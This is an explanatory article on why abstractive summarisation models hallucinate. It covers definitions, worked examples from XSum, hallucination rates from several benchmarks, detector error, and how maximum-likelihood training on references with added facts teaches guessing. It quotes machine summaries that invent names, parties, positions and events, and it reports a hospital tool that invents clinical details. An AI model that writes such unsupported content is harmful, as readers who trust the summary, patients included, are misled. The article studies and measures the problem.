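# Why abstractive summarisation models hallucinate, and why extractive methods avoid it

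## What do summarisation models do, and what counts as a hallucination?

In automatic summarisation, a computer program produces a shorter version of a text that keeps its main information. Extractive summarisers copy selected sentences, or parts of sentences, from the text, while abstractive summarisers write new sentences. Abstractive summaries usually read better, and the large language models that now write most machine summaries produce this kind. However, some abstractive summaries contain statements that the original text does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. An extractive summariser cannot invent sentences, though its selection may still give a wrong impression.

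Take a short invented news item as the source, the text to summarise:

> The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road swimming pool. An officer told members that repairs to the roof would have cost £2 million. A petition against the closure gathered 4,000 signatures. The pool will shut at the end of March.

An extractive summary might consist of the first and last sentences, word for word. An abstractive one might read: "A council will shut a swimming pool in March rather than spend £2 million on its roof." This is shorter and draws on three of the four sentences, but "rather than" states a reason for the closure that the source only implies. Most people would accept that small addition. They should not accept a summary that put the pool in Cambridge, which has a well-known Mill Road, or said that 4,000 people voted against the closure. The first error is a guess from general knowledge,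 and the second distorts information in the source.

Extractive and abstractive summarisation lie on a continuum. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) sorts summary sentences by how they copy the source. Some repeat a whole source sentence, some take a fragment of one, some delete words from one, and some join fragments of several. Others go further and reword the source.

### How a model writes a summary

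Researchers first measured the problem in sequence-to-sequence models. In these networks, an encoder reads the source and a decoder writes the summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) describes a representative example, built for news articles.

Its encoder turns each source word into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through layers that mix each word's numbers with those of its neighbours. By the last layer, the numbers for "Goldsmith" also carry something of the words around it. The decoder then takes whatever it has written so far, weighs which parts of the encoded source bear on the next word (researchers call this attention), and computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, 50,000 of them here. A function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.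 The result is a distribution

p(next token | tokens written so far, source)

and a decoding procedure turns it into text. The simplest procedure takes the most probable token each time. Narayan and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial summaries going at once, ten in their case, and finally returns the one with the best overall probability. Each chosen token goes back into the decoder as input for the next step, until the model produces an end marker or reaches its length limit.

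At every step, the model assigns some probability to every word in its vocabulary, whether or not the word occurs in the source. The source only influences these probabilities, and nothing checks the growing sentence against it for truth.

A prompted large language model does the same job with one network instead of two halves. It takes the source and the request as the start of a text and continues that text token by token. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version in which the request was "TL;DR" after the article.

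### Two collections of news articles

Much of the evidence comes from two datasets, and they differ in a way that matters.

Narayan and colleagues assembled XSum from 226,711 BBC articles dating from 2010 to 2017. Each article opens with a sentence, typically written by the article's own author, that tells readers what the story is about. Narayan and colleagues used that sentence as the reference summary, the human-written text that a model learns to reproduce and that scorers compare its output with. The rest of the article became the source. The source averages 431 words and the reference 23. Readers see the opening sentence above the rest of the story, so the journalist need not repeat a first name or a date from it below, which affects what a model learns from such pairs.

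CNN/Daily Mail has about 287,000 training articles from the two outlets. Its reference summaries are the bullet-point highlights that accompanied each story, averaging 46 words at CNN and 55 at the Daily Mail. These highlights stay closer to the article's wording than XSum's references do. Narayan and colleagues found that 17 percent of the words in the highlights are missing from the source, compared with 36 percent for XSum. For pairs of adjacent words, the figures are 54 and 83 percent.

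### The Goldsmith article

Maynez and colleagues open their paper with an XSum article and summaries of it by five models trained on XSum. The article reports that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative MP, has won his party's nomination for mayor of London with 70 percent of 9,227 votes in an online primary. His main rival will probably be Labour's Sadiq Khan. The current mayor, Boris Johnson, steps down "next year". Goldsmith also hopes to "reach out" to supporters of UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the European Union. The models' input omitted the BBC's opening sentence, "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives".

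| System | What it wrote | What the source does not support |
|---|---|---|
| PtGen, a recurrent network able to copy source words | "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", then a muddle about a Conservative MP | the party role, the first name, the victory |
| TConvS2S, the convolutional model of Narayan and colleagues | "Former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith" will stand for mayor | "former" |
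| TranS2S, a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) with no pre-training | "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is the candidate for next mayor | Khan's time as mayor |
| GPT-Tuned, an early GPT language model with further training on XSum | "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate" in 2016 | the surname, the party, the year |
| BertS2S, a Transformer that starts from the pre-trained model BERT | "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election" | nothing |

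Maynez and colleagues define a hallucination as a span of the summary that the source does not support. Paraphrases of the source and anything a reader can infer from it do not count as hallucinations.

They then divide hallucinations by where the material came from. "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is intrinsic: Khan, London and the office of mayor are all in the article, and the model has put them together wrongly. Durmus and colleagues give a purer case, in which the source reports the death of the world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898, and the summary has her dying on that date. "Nigel" is extrinsic, since no Nigel appears in the article. (UKIP's leader at the time was Nigel Farage, which is probably where the name came from.)

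"2016" is also extrinsic, but it is correct. The article doesn't give the year of the election, only Johnson's departure "next year", so a reader would need the publication date to work it out. GPT-Tuned added the right year to a sentence that also contains a non-existent MP.

Later writers define these terms slightly differently. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it. The two schemes often agree, but not always. The article does not establish whether Goldsmith had been a mayoral candidate before, so "former London mayoral candidate" is intrinsic for Maynez and colleagues, because it misuses the article's own words, but looks extrinsic by the later rule. Ji and colleagues' own example of an intrinsic error would be extrinsic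 for Maynez and colleagues, because the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, a year the source never mentions. Counts of the two types in different papers are therefore not exactly comparable. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several such overlapping schemes and takes them as a sign that the field has not agreed on its categories.

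### Faithful and factual

A summary is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true of the world. A faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake, so it is not factual. A summary can also be true but unfaithful. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a summary that contains "water is odorless" when the source passage asserts that water has a smell.

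Ji and colleagues point to earlier work that used "factual" to mean what others call "faithful", because it took the source itself as the standard of fact. The meaning of "hallucination" has also changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the input, through summarisation, to its common present use for any fluent falsehood. In the paper's example, a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street but, when asked for his address, answers that he is fictional and has none. Someone who works on summarisation might call that answer a hallucination, while someone who works on open-ended question answering might call it correct.

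Their remedy is to make the standard explicit. An evaluator first states what determines the truth (for a summary, the source) and which authority takes precedence if two conflict. The evaluator then splits the output into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and marks each as true, false or unknown. One false claim makes the output a hallucination. Read literally, this is more lenient on additions than the 2020 definition, because a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts would be marked unknown. "2016" would then not be a hallucination. Summarisation researchers still count it as one, but disagree about whether such additions are a problem.

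### Is a true addition a fault?

Maynez and colleagues hold that hallucinations are "acceptable if they lead to better summaries that are factual". They argue that people who summarise put a text in their own words and draw on background knowledge. A good sports report shows an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience has to supply the knowledge that audience lacks. BBC journalists do the same. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, the journalist will still write "President Obama", and readers don't object.

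*Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) has perhaps the best example for this side. A BBC article on the migrant crisis refers only to "Mr Juncker", which the machine summary expands to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name are correct, but neither is in the source. A reader who has only the summary needs them, so a rule that removes them makes the summary worse.

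The stricter view judges a summary by what a reader can check. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turn this into a test in which annotators put "according to the article" in front of a statement and ask whether the result is accurate. For example, "According to the article, the election is in 2016" fails. A summary passes only if every part follows from the source, so a small change of detail can make it fail. Annotators don't judge whether the summary is true in the world, and Rashkin and colleagues treat the source's reliability as a separate matter.

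The reason for being this strict is that readers can't tell a true addition from a false one. People read a summary instead of the source, and nothing in the sentence shows them that "Mr Juncker" came from the source and "Jean-Claude" from the model's training. Additions are also harder to check, because verifying them means searching beyond the source. Ji and colleagues give this difficulty as the reason why most of the literature treats even helpful additions with caution. In a summary of a patient's notes, a plausible detail from general medical knowledge could do real harm. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues' annotators also found that over 90 percent of the extrinsic additions they checked were wrong.

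Benchmarks for current models have mostly adopted the strict definition. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, give each model a document and tell it to answer from that document alone, even where the model's other knowledge conflicts with it. The current version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), still counts a whole response as inaccurate if it contains a single unsupported claim. Because that rule alone would reward saying very little, the benchmark also still disqualifies responses that don't answer the request. One sample response to a request for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy calls it renewable and clean, with "some challenges too". The judges disqualify this response even though the document supports every word.

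Neither side has a definition that settles every case. Rashkin and colleagues concede that their test depends on background knowledge. A source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only if the reader knows that those films are the trilogy. Bao and colleagues tried to account for the dispute in their labels. Their annotators, most of them specialists, marked a hallucination as "benign" if a reader would accept or welcome it, "unwanted" if not, and "questionable" if people might disagree that it was one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.75 on summaries that were clearly clean or clearly bad, and 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a third category and benign cases counted as clean.

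The choice of what counts as a hallucination also changes how models rank. Among the ten models in that study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth when only unwanted hallucinations counted, and joint seventh when questionable and benign ones counted too.

The strict definition seems better for measuring hallucination, because it requires checking the summary only against the source, and the truth of any addition can be checked separately. Whether a true addition does harm depends on who asked for the summary and why. Someone who asked what a contract says has more to lose from such an addition than someone catching up on the news.

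### Scoring a summary by machine

For years the standard score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures the overlap of words between a machine summary and the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The usual form of ROUGE-1 is

2 × (words in common) / (words in summary + words in reference)

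expressed as a percentage. The BertS2S summary of the Goldsmith article has eleven words and the BBC's sentence sixteen, with nine in common. That gives 18/27, or 66.7, the highest of the five.

Changing "Zac" to "Nigel" in that summary loses one match and lowers its score to 16/27, or 59.3, still well above the other four, the best of which has 50.0. ROUGE gives a name the same weight as "the". Narayan and colleagues print another summary of the same article, in which Goldsmith "has been elected as the new mayor of London". It scores 53.3, more than the 50.0 of the summary that merely misuses "former". The scorer strips word endings before comparing words, so the false "elected" counts as a match for the BBC's "election".

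ROUGE also doesn't compare a summary with the source. The unsupported "2016" raised GPT-Tuned's score because the BBC's reference sentence also contains it, while a sentence copied from the source can score low. Narayan and colleagues selected the article sentence that overlaps most with the reference. It lists the Liberal Democrat, Green and UKIP candidates but leaves out Goldsmith, and it scores 34.1, below all five machine summaries, including the one that wrongly describes Khan as a former mayor. Extractive summaries generally score low on XSum, where the first sentence of the source averages 16.3, compared with 40.7 for the first four sentences of Daily Mail articles.

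Entailment offers a more direct check. One text entails another if anybody who accepts the first must accept the second, and researchers can train a classifier to estimate the probability that a source entails a summary. Maynez and colleagues compared such a classifier and ROUGE-1 with their annotators' judgements of faithfulness. The rank correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match in ordering, was 0.43 for entailment and 0.20 for ROUGE-1. The correlation for entailment is still only moderate, and the classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences rather than whole articles. Maynez and colleagues also point out that a program can always pass this check by copying only the article's first sentence, because every article entails its own first sentence.

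## How often do abstractive summaries contain unsupported content?

Published hallucination rates range from under 1 percent of summaries to over 90 percent. Both extremes come from models released about a year apart and tested on articles from the same collection, so better models probably explain only part of the gap. Much of the gap comes from which articles researchers chose and how they counted hallucinations.

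### The 2020 count on XSum

Maynez and colleagues randomly sampled 500 articles from XSum's test set and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four by models and one by the BBC journalist. They left out GPT-Tuned, whose ROUGE scores were far below the rest. Three trained annotators read each article and its summaries, marked every unsupported span and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common.

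| Who wrote the summaries | With an intrinsic error (%) | With an extrinsic error (%) | With either (%) | Faithful, or unfaithful but true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not checked |

About three in four machine summaries contained something that the article did not support, as did a similar share of the journalists' own summary sentences, which often give names and dates missing from the rest of the story. The models differed from the journalists mainly in making more than twice as many intrinsic errors. PtGen, which can copy words from the article but still combine them wrongly, had the fewest extrinsic errors and the most intrinsic ones.

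The last column comes from a second round, in which annotators could search the web and judged whether each hallucinated summary was true as a whole. BertS2S did best, but only 7.8 percent of its summaries contained a hallucination but were true. That is about one in nine of its hallucinated summaries. The other 89 percent were false according to the table, slightly under the "over 90%" in the paper's text. For the other three models, between 3 and 7 percent of the hallucinated summaries were true. Maynez and colleagues credit the difference to pre-training, which had exposed BertS2S to far more text about the world.

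XSum is probably close to a worst case. All four models learned from reference summaries, three-quarters of which contained unsupported material, so their rates shouldn't be read as typical of machine summaries.

### How many of the additions are true?

Cao and colleagues also studied XSum, with much more favourable results. They extracted 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) from 800 summaries by BART, a stronger pre-trained sequence-to-sequence model. The source articles supported 68 percent of the entities. Another 15.5 percent were added but true, 14.8 percent were added and either false or could not be confirmed by searching, and 2 percent misused information from the article. Just over half of the added entities were therefore true, compared with about a tenth of the hallucinated summaries in the 2020 study.

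The difference arises mainly because Maynez and colleagues' annotators gave one verdict per summary, so a single false detail outweighed any number of true ones, while Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately. In GPT-Tuned's sentence about the Goldsmith election, for example, Cao and colleagues would count "2016" as a true addition, but Maynez and colleagues' annotators would mark the whole sentence false because of the non-existent MP. Counting entities also misses invented events, such as the claim that Goldsmith "has been elected" mayor, because every name in the summary may be correct.

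BART probably also encoded more factual knowledge than the models in the 2020 study. The pre-trained model in that study already had the highest share of true additions, and BART was a later and better one. Maynez and colleagues also accepted a summary as true only if all three annotators agreed, which lowers their figure further. The two results are compatible, but Cao and colleagues' is the better guide to whether a particular added name is right, and it puts the chance at roughly 50%.

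### Language models misread more than they add

The models in both studies had been trained on XSum's references. Prompted large language models make a different mix of errors. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked 14 of these models for a concise summary of each of 1,278 CNN/Daily Mail articles. GPT-3.5 then split every summary into atomic claims and labelled each claim as entailed by the article or not. A model's score is the share of unsupported claims in each summary, averaged over all its summaries.

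GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B scored 2 percent, GPT-4 3 percent and Mistral 7B 6 percent. OLMo 7B, a small model with public training data, scored 9 percent, and the weakest, Alpaca 7B, scored 70 percent. GPT-3.5 judged the models' output, including its own. When people checked 100 of its verdicts, they agreed with 91. At that level of agreement, it can distinguish OLMo from Alpaca, but it can't reliably distinguish a model at 2 percent from one at 4 percent.

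Ravichander and colleagues then read 100 of the flagged claims from the better models, after discarding ambiguous cases. In 83 of them the model had misused material from the article (an intrinsic error), and in 17 it had added a fact from outside (an extrinsic error). Most often the summary named the wrong person or thing, or misstated what somebody did. The 2020 study had found the opposite balance, with extrinsic errors more than three times as common as intrinsic ones.

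OLMo produced 11 of the 17 outside facts. Ravichander and colleagues coded 50 more of its errors and found that 46 percent were extrinsic, so the older pattern had not disappeared from small models. Nearly a third of the additions they could identify concerned time, like "2016" in the Goldsmith summary. For each of these additions, they sampled ten relevant documents from OLMo's training data and found no support for any of them.

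The stronger models therefore seem to add outside facts only rarely, but the comparison with 2020 is limited because the articles changed along with the models. XSum's articles lack their opening sentences, which leaves gaps for a model to fill, while the CNN/Daily Mail articles are complete. Determining how much of the reversal is due to the models would require coding modern models' errors on XSum in the same way.

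### Hard passages

An average over ordinary news stories can hide bad results on difficult ones, so Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from difficult passages. They started with the articles on a public leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, and ran five automatic detectors over ten models' summaries of each. They kept the passages on which the detectors disagreed most. Some are deliberately misleading, such as one that mixes facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. The final set has 75 passages and 750 summaries, and at least two people annotated each summary.

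Unwanted hallucinations appeared in 40 percent of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate, and in 73 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's, the highest. Including questionable and benign cases raises GPT-4o's rate to 67 percent and Command-R's to 92 percent. Bao and colleagues warn that these rates hold only for difficult passages.

Automatic detectors did badly on FaithBench. Detectors are usually scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries they catch and the share of clean summaries they pass. The best detector scored 62 percent, while guessing scores 50. For nine of the thirteen detectors, over 70 percent of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations passed as clean, so counts that rely on these detectors will tend to be too low. Human annotators also found the task hard, and their agreement could be as low as chance before they discussed their disagreements.

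Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used those human annotations in FaithJudge, a system in which a language model judges a new summary after seeing other models' annotated summaries of the same article. They chose OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting as the judge. To test it, they hid the labels of one summary at a time and showed it the other nine with their labels. Excluding borderline cases, it reached a balanced accuracy of 84 percent, compared with 69 percent for the best detector that worked without such examples. However, FaithJudge only works on articles that people have already annotated.

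They applied it to newer models on 72 of the FaithBench passages and on 150 articles from RAGTruth, an earlier annotated collection. These are some of the results, as the percentage of summaries that the judge rejected:

| Model | 72 FaithBench passages | 150 RAGTruth articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 7 |
| o3-mini-high | 35 | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39 | 15 |
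| GPT-4o | 40 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51 | 13 |

Each model fails 2.5 to 4.5 times as often on the harder passages. Tamber and colleagues kept only articles on which at least one of six older models had hallucinated, so even the right-hand column doesn't represent everyday articles.

### Vectara's leaderboard and the reasoning models

Vectara's leaderboard, which supplied FaithBench's articles, uses a cheaper method, in which a small trained detector called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries below that threshold, excluding articles that a model declined to summarise.

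By August 2025, the top models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had nearly equal hallucination rates on its original collection of about 1,000 mostly short articles. The best models' rates ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 percent, with o3-mini-high at 0.8 percent.

Those figures are almost certainly too low. HHEM's rate of 0.8 percent for o3-mini-high means about eight bad summaries in 1,000 articles, but FaithJudge rejected 25 of the model's summaries on 72 of those articles. In testing, FaithJudge wrongly rejected 13 percent of clean summaries, which would account for at most ten of the 25. That leaves at least 15, nearly twice HHEM's count for all 1,000 articles.

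In late 2025 Vectara moved to a new set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields that include law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex, such as a page from an electronic device's reference manual. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, infer nothing and stay under a fifth of the passage's length. Hallucination rates rose sharply. The lowest was 3.3 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, had 13.6 percent. Models hallucinated more on longer and more complex articles. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures are better evidence of how the articles affect hallucination than of how the best systems perform in late 2026.

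Vectara also pointed out that several reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10 percent. It would be easy to conclude that reasoning makes summaries less faithful, but other results point the other way. o3-mini-high is a reasoning model and was among the best on the old leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another one, came first of the twelve models in Tamber and colleagues' overall ranking. In the later results on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), a version of DeepSeek-R1 has a rate of 9.8 percent and GPT-4o, which does not reason first, 15.9. (These overall figures also cover question answering and descriptions written from data.)

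A fair test would run one model on the same articles with its reasoning on and off. Neither Vectara's announcement nor Tamber and colleagues' ranking includes that comparison. For now, the claim holds for certain models on Vectara's newer articles, as scored by Vectara's detector, and may not hold more widely.

### Summaries of medical records

Hospitals already use such tools, and errors matter more there. In a 2025 study in *PLOS Digital Health*, 42 percent of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency department visits contained hallucinations and 47 percent contained omissions. An omitted allergy could hurt a patient as badly as an invented one, but none of the hallucination rates given so far include omissions. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own scoring.

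A more recent preprint by Bodanki and colleagues examines a generative tool built into a hospital's electronic records. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), doctors found the tool easy to use, but it regularly invented clinical details and ignored the vast majority of patient records. The 12 percent can't be compared with the 42 percent to show that hospital tools have improved more than threefold, because "of time" might refer to whole summaries or to single statements, and that choice alone can change a rate several times over.

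### Why the rates differ

Suppose that each claim in a summary has a probability p of being unsupported, and that errors fall independently. A summary of n claims then contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

In Ravichander and colleagues' test, GPT-4 got 3 percent of claims wrong. At that rate, 26 percent of ten-claim summaries would contain at least one error. Cao and colleagues found that the article did not support 32 percent of the entities in their BART summaries. With about 3.5 entities per summary, 75 percent of summaries would contain an unsupported entity, which is close to what Maynez and colleagues counted for other models on the same dataset. The same output could therefore have an error rate of about a third if entities are counted and three-quarters if summaries are counted. Both summary-level estimates assume that errors occur independently, and the true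 shares are lower if errors cluster in a few summaries.

The rate per summary is more useful to someone about to rely on a single summary, but longer summaries tend to do worse on it because each extra claim could be unsupported.

The measured rate also depends on what counts as a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues found that about 1,530 of the 2,000 machine summaries were hallucinated when all three annotators had to agree. They used a looser rule to choose summaries for the truth check, apparently a mark by any one annotator, and the number rose to 1,869, or 93 percent. On FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rises from 48 percent to 83 percent when questionable and benign cases are included.

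The choice of passages can produce an even larger gap. Bao and colleagues' annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 30 of GPT-4o's 75 summaries, a rate of 40 percent. The 75 source passages came from a collection of about 1,000. If GPT-4o had summarised all the others perfectly, its rate on the full collection would have been 3 percent.

Finally, automatic detectors distort the rates that they report. Let h be the true share of hallucinated summaries, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean summaries that it wrongly rejects. The reported rate is then

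s × h + f × (1 − h)

On FaithBench's clear-cut cases, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries (81 percent) and wrongly rejected 27 of 203 clean ones (13 percent). Adjusting for these rates lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate on the harder passages from 25 percent to about 17, and raises Llama 4 Maverick's from 51 to about 56. FaithJudge therefore overstates low hallucination rates and understates high ones. Tamber and colleagues noticed the understatement, since FaithJudge rejected fewer summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen than the human annotators had.

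Detector errors distort the reported rates most for the best models. If a model hallucinated in 2 percent of its summaries, a detector with these error rates would report about 15 percent, and nearly all of those would be false alarms. FaithJudge rejected only 7 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's summaries of easier articles, so it must make fewer false alarms on them. HHEM, used on the older leaderboard, instead missed most hallucinations. Neither detector is accurate enough to establish differences of one or two percentage points between leading models.

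## Why does training on human summaries teach a model to add facts?

A sequence-to-sequence model learns to summarise from pairs of sources and reference summaries. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, so that each reference becomes more probable given its source. For a source x and a reference with tokens y₁ to y_T, training minimises

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where the sum runs over all T tokens. Researchers call this quantity the log loss and the procedure maximum-likelihood training. At each position the model receives the source and the human writer's words so far, and the penalty depends on how much probability it gives to the writer's next word. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.7 and 0.01 costs 4.6.

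The model uses the source x to predict each word, but no term in the sum measures whether x supports yₜ. The BBC's sentence about Zac Goldsmith contains "Goldsmith", which appears throughout the article, and "2016", which never appears in it. Raising the probability of either word lowers the loss in the same way, but raising the probability of a supported word that the journalist didn't use does not lower it. Maynez and colleagues write that this kind of training "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful".

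### What the journalist knew

The loss trains a model to imitate reference summaries, so it does harm mainly when those references add facts missing from their sources, as XSum's often do. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) includes an article about a 28-year-old rugby player, named only as Lam, who has re-signed for Bristol. The reference calls him "Bristol flanker Jack Lam" and mentions a contract "with the Championship club until 2018". The article doesn't give his first name, his position, the club's division or the contract's end date, though a rugby reporter would know them.

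Training on this pair raises the probability of "Jack" before "Lam". Since the article doesn't give the first name, the model can only produce it from what it learned in earlier training about who plays for Bristol, or from what such players are usually called. Training on the pair reinforces both equally.

In small samples checked by hand, *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen et al., 2022) found that the source did not support 18 percent of the words in XSum's reference summaries, compared with under 2 percent for CNN/Daily Mail. The problem also occurs outside news. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) describes medical summaries that include the phrase "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that the source doesn't give. Models trained on these summaries reproduce the phrase with the wrong date.

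### A toy case

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that 100 training articles are very similar and that each refers to its main figure as "Mr" and a surname. In 70 of the references the journalist supplies a first name, and in the other 30 keeps "Mr". Nothing in an article indicates which kind of reference it has. If q is the probability that the model gives to a first name, the loss at that position, added up over the 100 references, is

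−70 log q − 30 log(1 − q)

The total loss is lowest where 70/q = 30/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7 and a loss of 61. A model with q = 0.01 would have a loss of 323, and one that gave first names zero probability would have an infinite loss. Training therefore pushes the model towards the journalists' rate.

The journalists added a first name 70 percent of the time, so the model gives that option a probability of 0.7. A decoding procedure that always takes the likelier option then adds a first name for every article of this type.

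This treats "a first name" as a single option, but a real model has to pick a particular name. If the 0.7 is spread over many names and the most probable has only 0.2, "Mr" is more probable than any of them at 0.3, so the model adds no name. Assuming that a more probable detail always makes for a more probable summary, King and colleagues show that a model that maximises likelihood includes a detail exactly when its best guess is more probable than leaving the detail out, even if that guess is more likely wrong than right.

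King and colleagues found that in XSum, when an article refers to someone as "Mr" or "Ms" and the reference summary mentions the same person, the summary always gives a first name. BART, trained on these summaries, also always gave a first name, and it was often wrong.

They also looked at 43 reference summaries about football signings. All of them gave the player's full name and 88 percent gave his position, so a model would give leaving out the position a probability of about 12 percent. A common position such as midfielder can easily be more probable than that. When the striker Brian Graham joined Cheltenham Town, BART's summary described him as "Hibernian midfielder Scott Graham". The name "Scott" may have come from the article's description of him as a "29-year-old Scot". Across its summaries of football signings, BART chose the most common positions even more often than the journalists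 had, as the toy case would lead us to expect.

In another test, King and colleagues wrote nine versions of a three-sentence story about a fatal fire, varying the type of building and the made-up location. BART got the location wrong in all nine summaries. Eight mentioned arrests or people in hospital, which are common in BBC reports of fires but were not in the story.

### Why the log loss is sensitive to bad references

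Kang and Hashimoto argue in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) that the log loss makes a model unusually sensitive to unsupported references. The penalty for giving a reference low probability has no upper limit, so the model has to leave some probability even for references that the source doesn't support.

In one study of 300 headlines from Gigaword, a large collection of news stories, a model would have had to add a new fact to reproduce 35 percent of them. One headline has Microsoft releasing software on "Thursday", although the accompanying text gives no day. A model that learns to predict that word also becomes more likely to add days of the week to other headlines, where they may be wrong. The unsupported headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. By those figures, they account for 47 percent of the total loss, so much of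 the pressure on the model during training comes from headlines with facts that aren't in the text.

### What a model learns first

If guessing comes from the references, it should increase as training goes on. Goyal and colleagues tested this with BART and Pegasus, a model pre-trained to write sentences removed from a document. They trained both on XSum, CNN/Daily Mail and MediaSum, a set of interviews from the American broadcaster NPR, and examined each model at ten stages of training. At each stage the model summarised 800 articles, and a classifier estimated how many summary sentences contained errors. The researchers expected errors to be most common early on and then gradually decline.

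On XSum the opposite happened. Both models began by copying heavily, a tendency they had from pre-training. BART's copying fell close to the references' level after a tenth of its training, and Pegasus's after about three-tenths. Copying then levelled off, but errors kept rising gradually. Over the same period BART's ROUGE-1 score rose from 41.9 to 44.7, so its summaries became less faithful even as they grew more like the references. This makes sense if some of the resemblance comes from guessed details. On the other two datasets, whose references have fewer unsupported details, errors mostly rose and fell with the amount of rewording.

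Goyal and colleagues also tracked the probability that the model gave to individual words in the reference summaries during training. For an XSum article about an alert over a suspect package at a politician's office in Belfast, the model soon gave a high probability to "package", which the article supports. It learned "Party", which the article doesn't support, later and gave it a lower probability. They report that unsupported words generally had lower probabilities throughout training, which suggests a way to filter them out.

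### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto had already built such a filter for whole summaries, called loss truncation. The model first trains on all the data, because early losses don't yet separate good references from bad ones, and a reference with an unsupported date can still help the model learn to write fluent sentences. The program then uses the losses of the last 10,000 examples to estimate the cut-off above which the worst fraction c of the data lies. From then on, it sets any loss above the cut-off to zero, so that example no longer affects the model.

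They also prove a limit on how easily the model's output can be distinguished from human writing. They measure the distance between the two on a scale from 0 to 1, and its square is at most half the model's mismatch with the retained examples, plus 2c + c². On Gigaword they set c to 0.6, which makes 2c + c² equal to 1.56. The squared distance can never exceed 1, so the limit rules nothing out there, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

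In the main evaluation of loss truncation, crowd workers scored how much of each headline's information was in the article. Loss truncation scored 3.79, compared with 3.51 for an ordinary model using beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines, which often contain outside facts. However, the version that scored 3.79 also generated several headlines and picked from those with the highest probability, so truncation may not account for all of the improvement.

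Goyal and colleagues apply the idea to single tokens. If ℓₜ is the loss on token t, the new loss is

L = Σₜ mₜℓₜ, where mₜ = 1 if ℓₜ < q and 0 otherwise

and q is a threshold that the program updates from the last 10,000 tokens. They trained BART on XSum normally for 5,000 steps, then for another 5,000 steps ignored the half of the tokens with the highest losses. In the reference about Jack Lam, this removed "Jack", "Championship" and "until 2018" and kept "Lam".

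The filter only measures how hard a token is to predict, so it makes mistakes. At one stage it removed "Bristol", even though the word is in the article. It also kept the second half of "flanker", a word the article doesn't support, because the ending is easy to predict after "flank".

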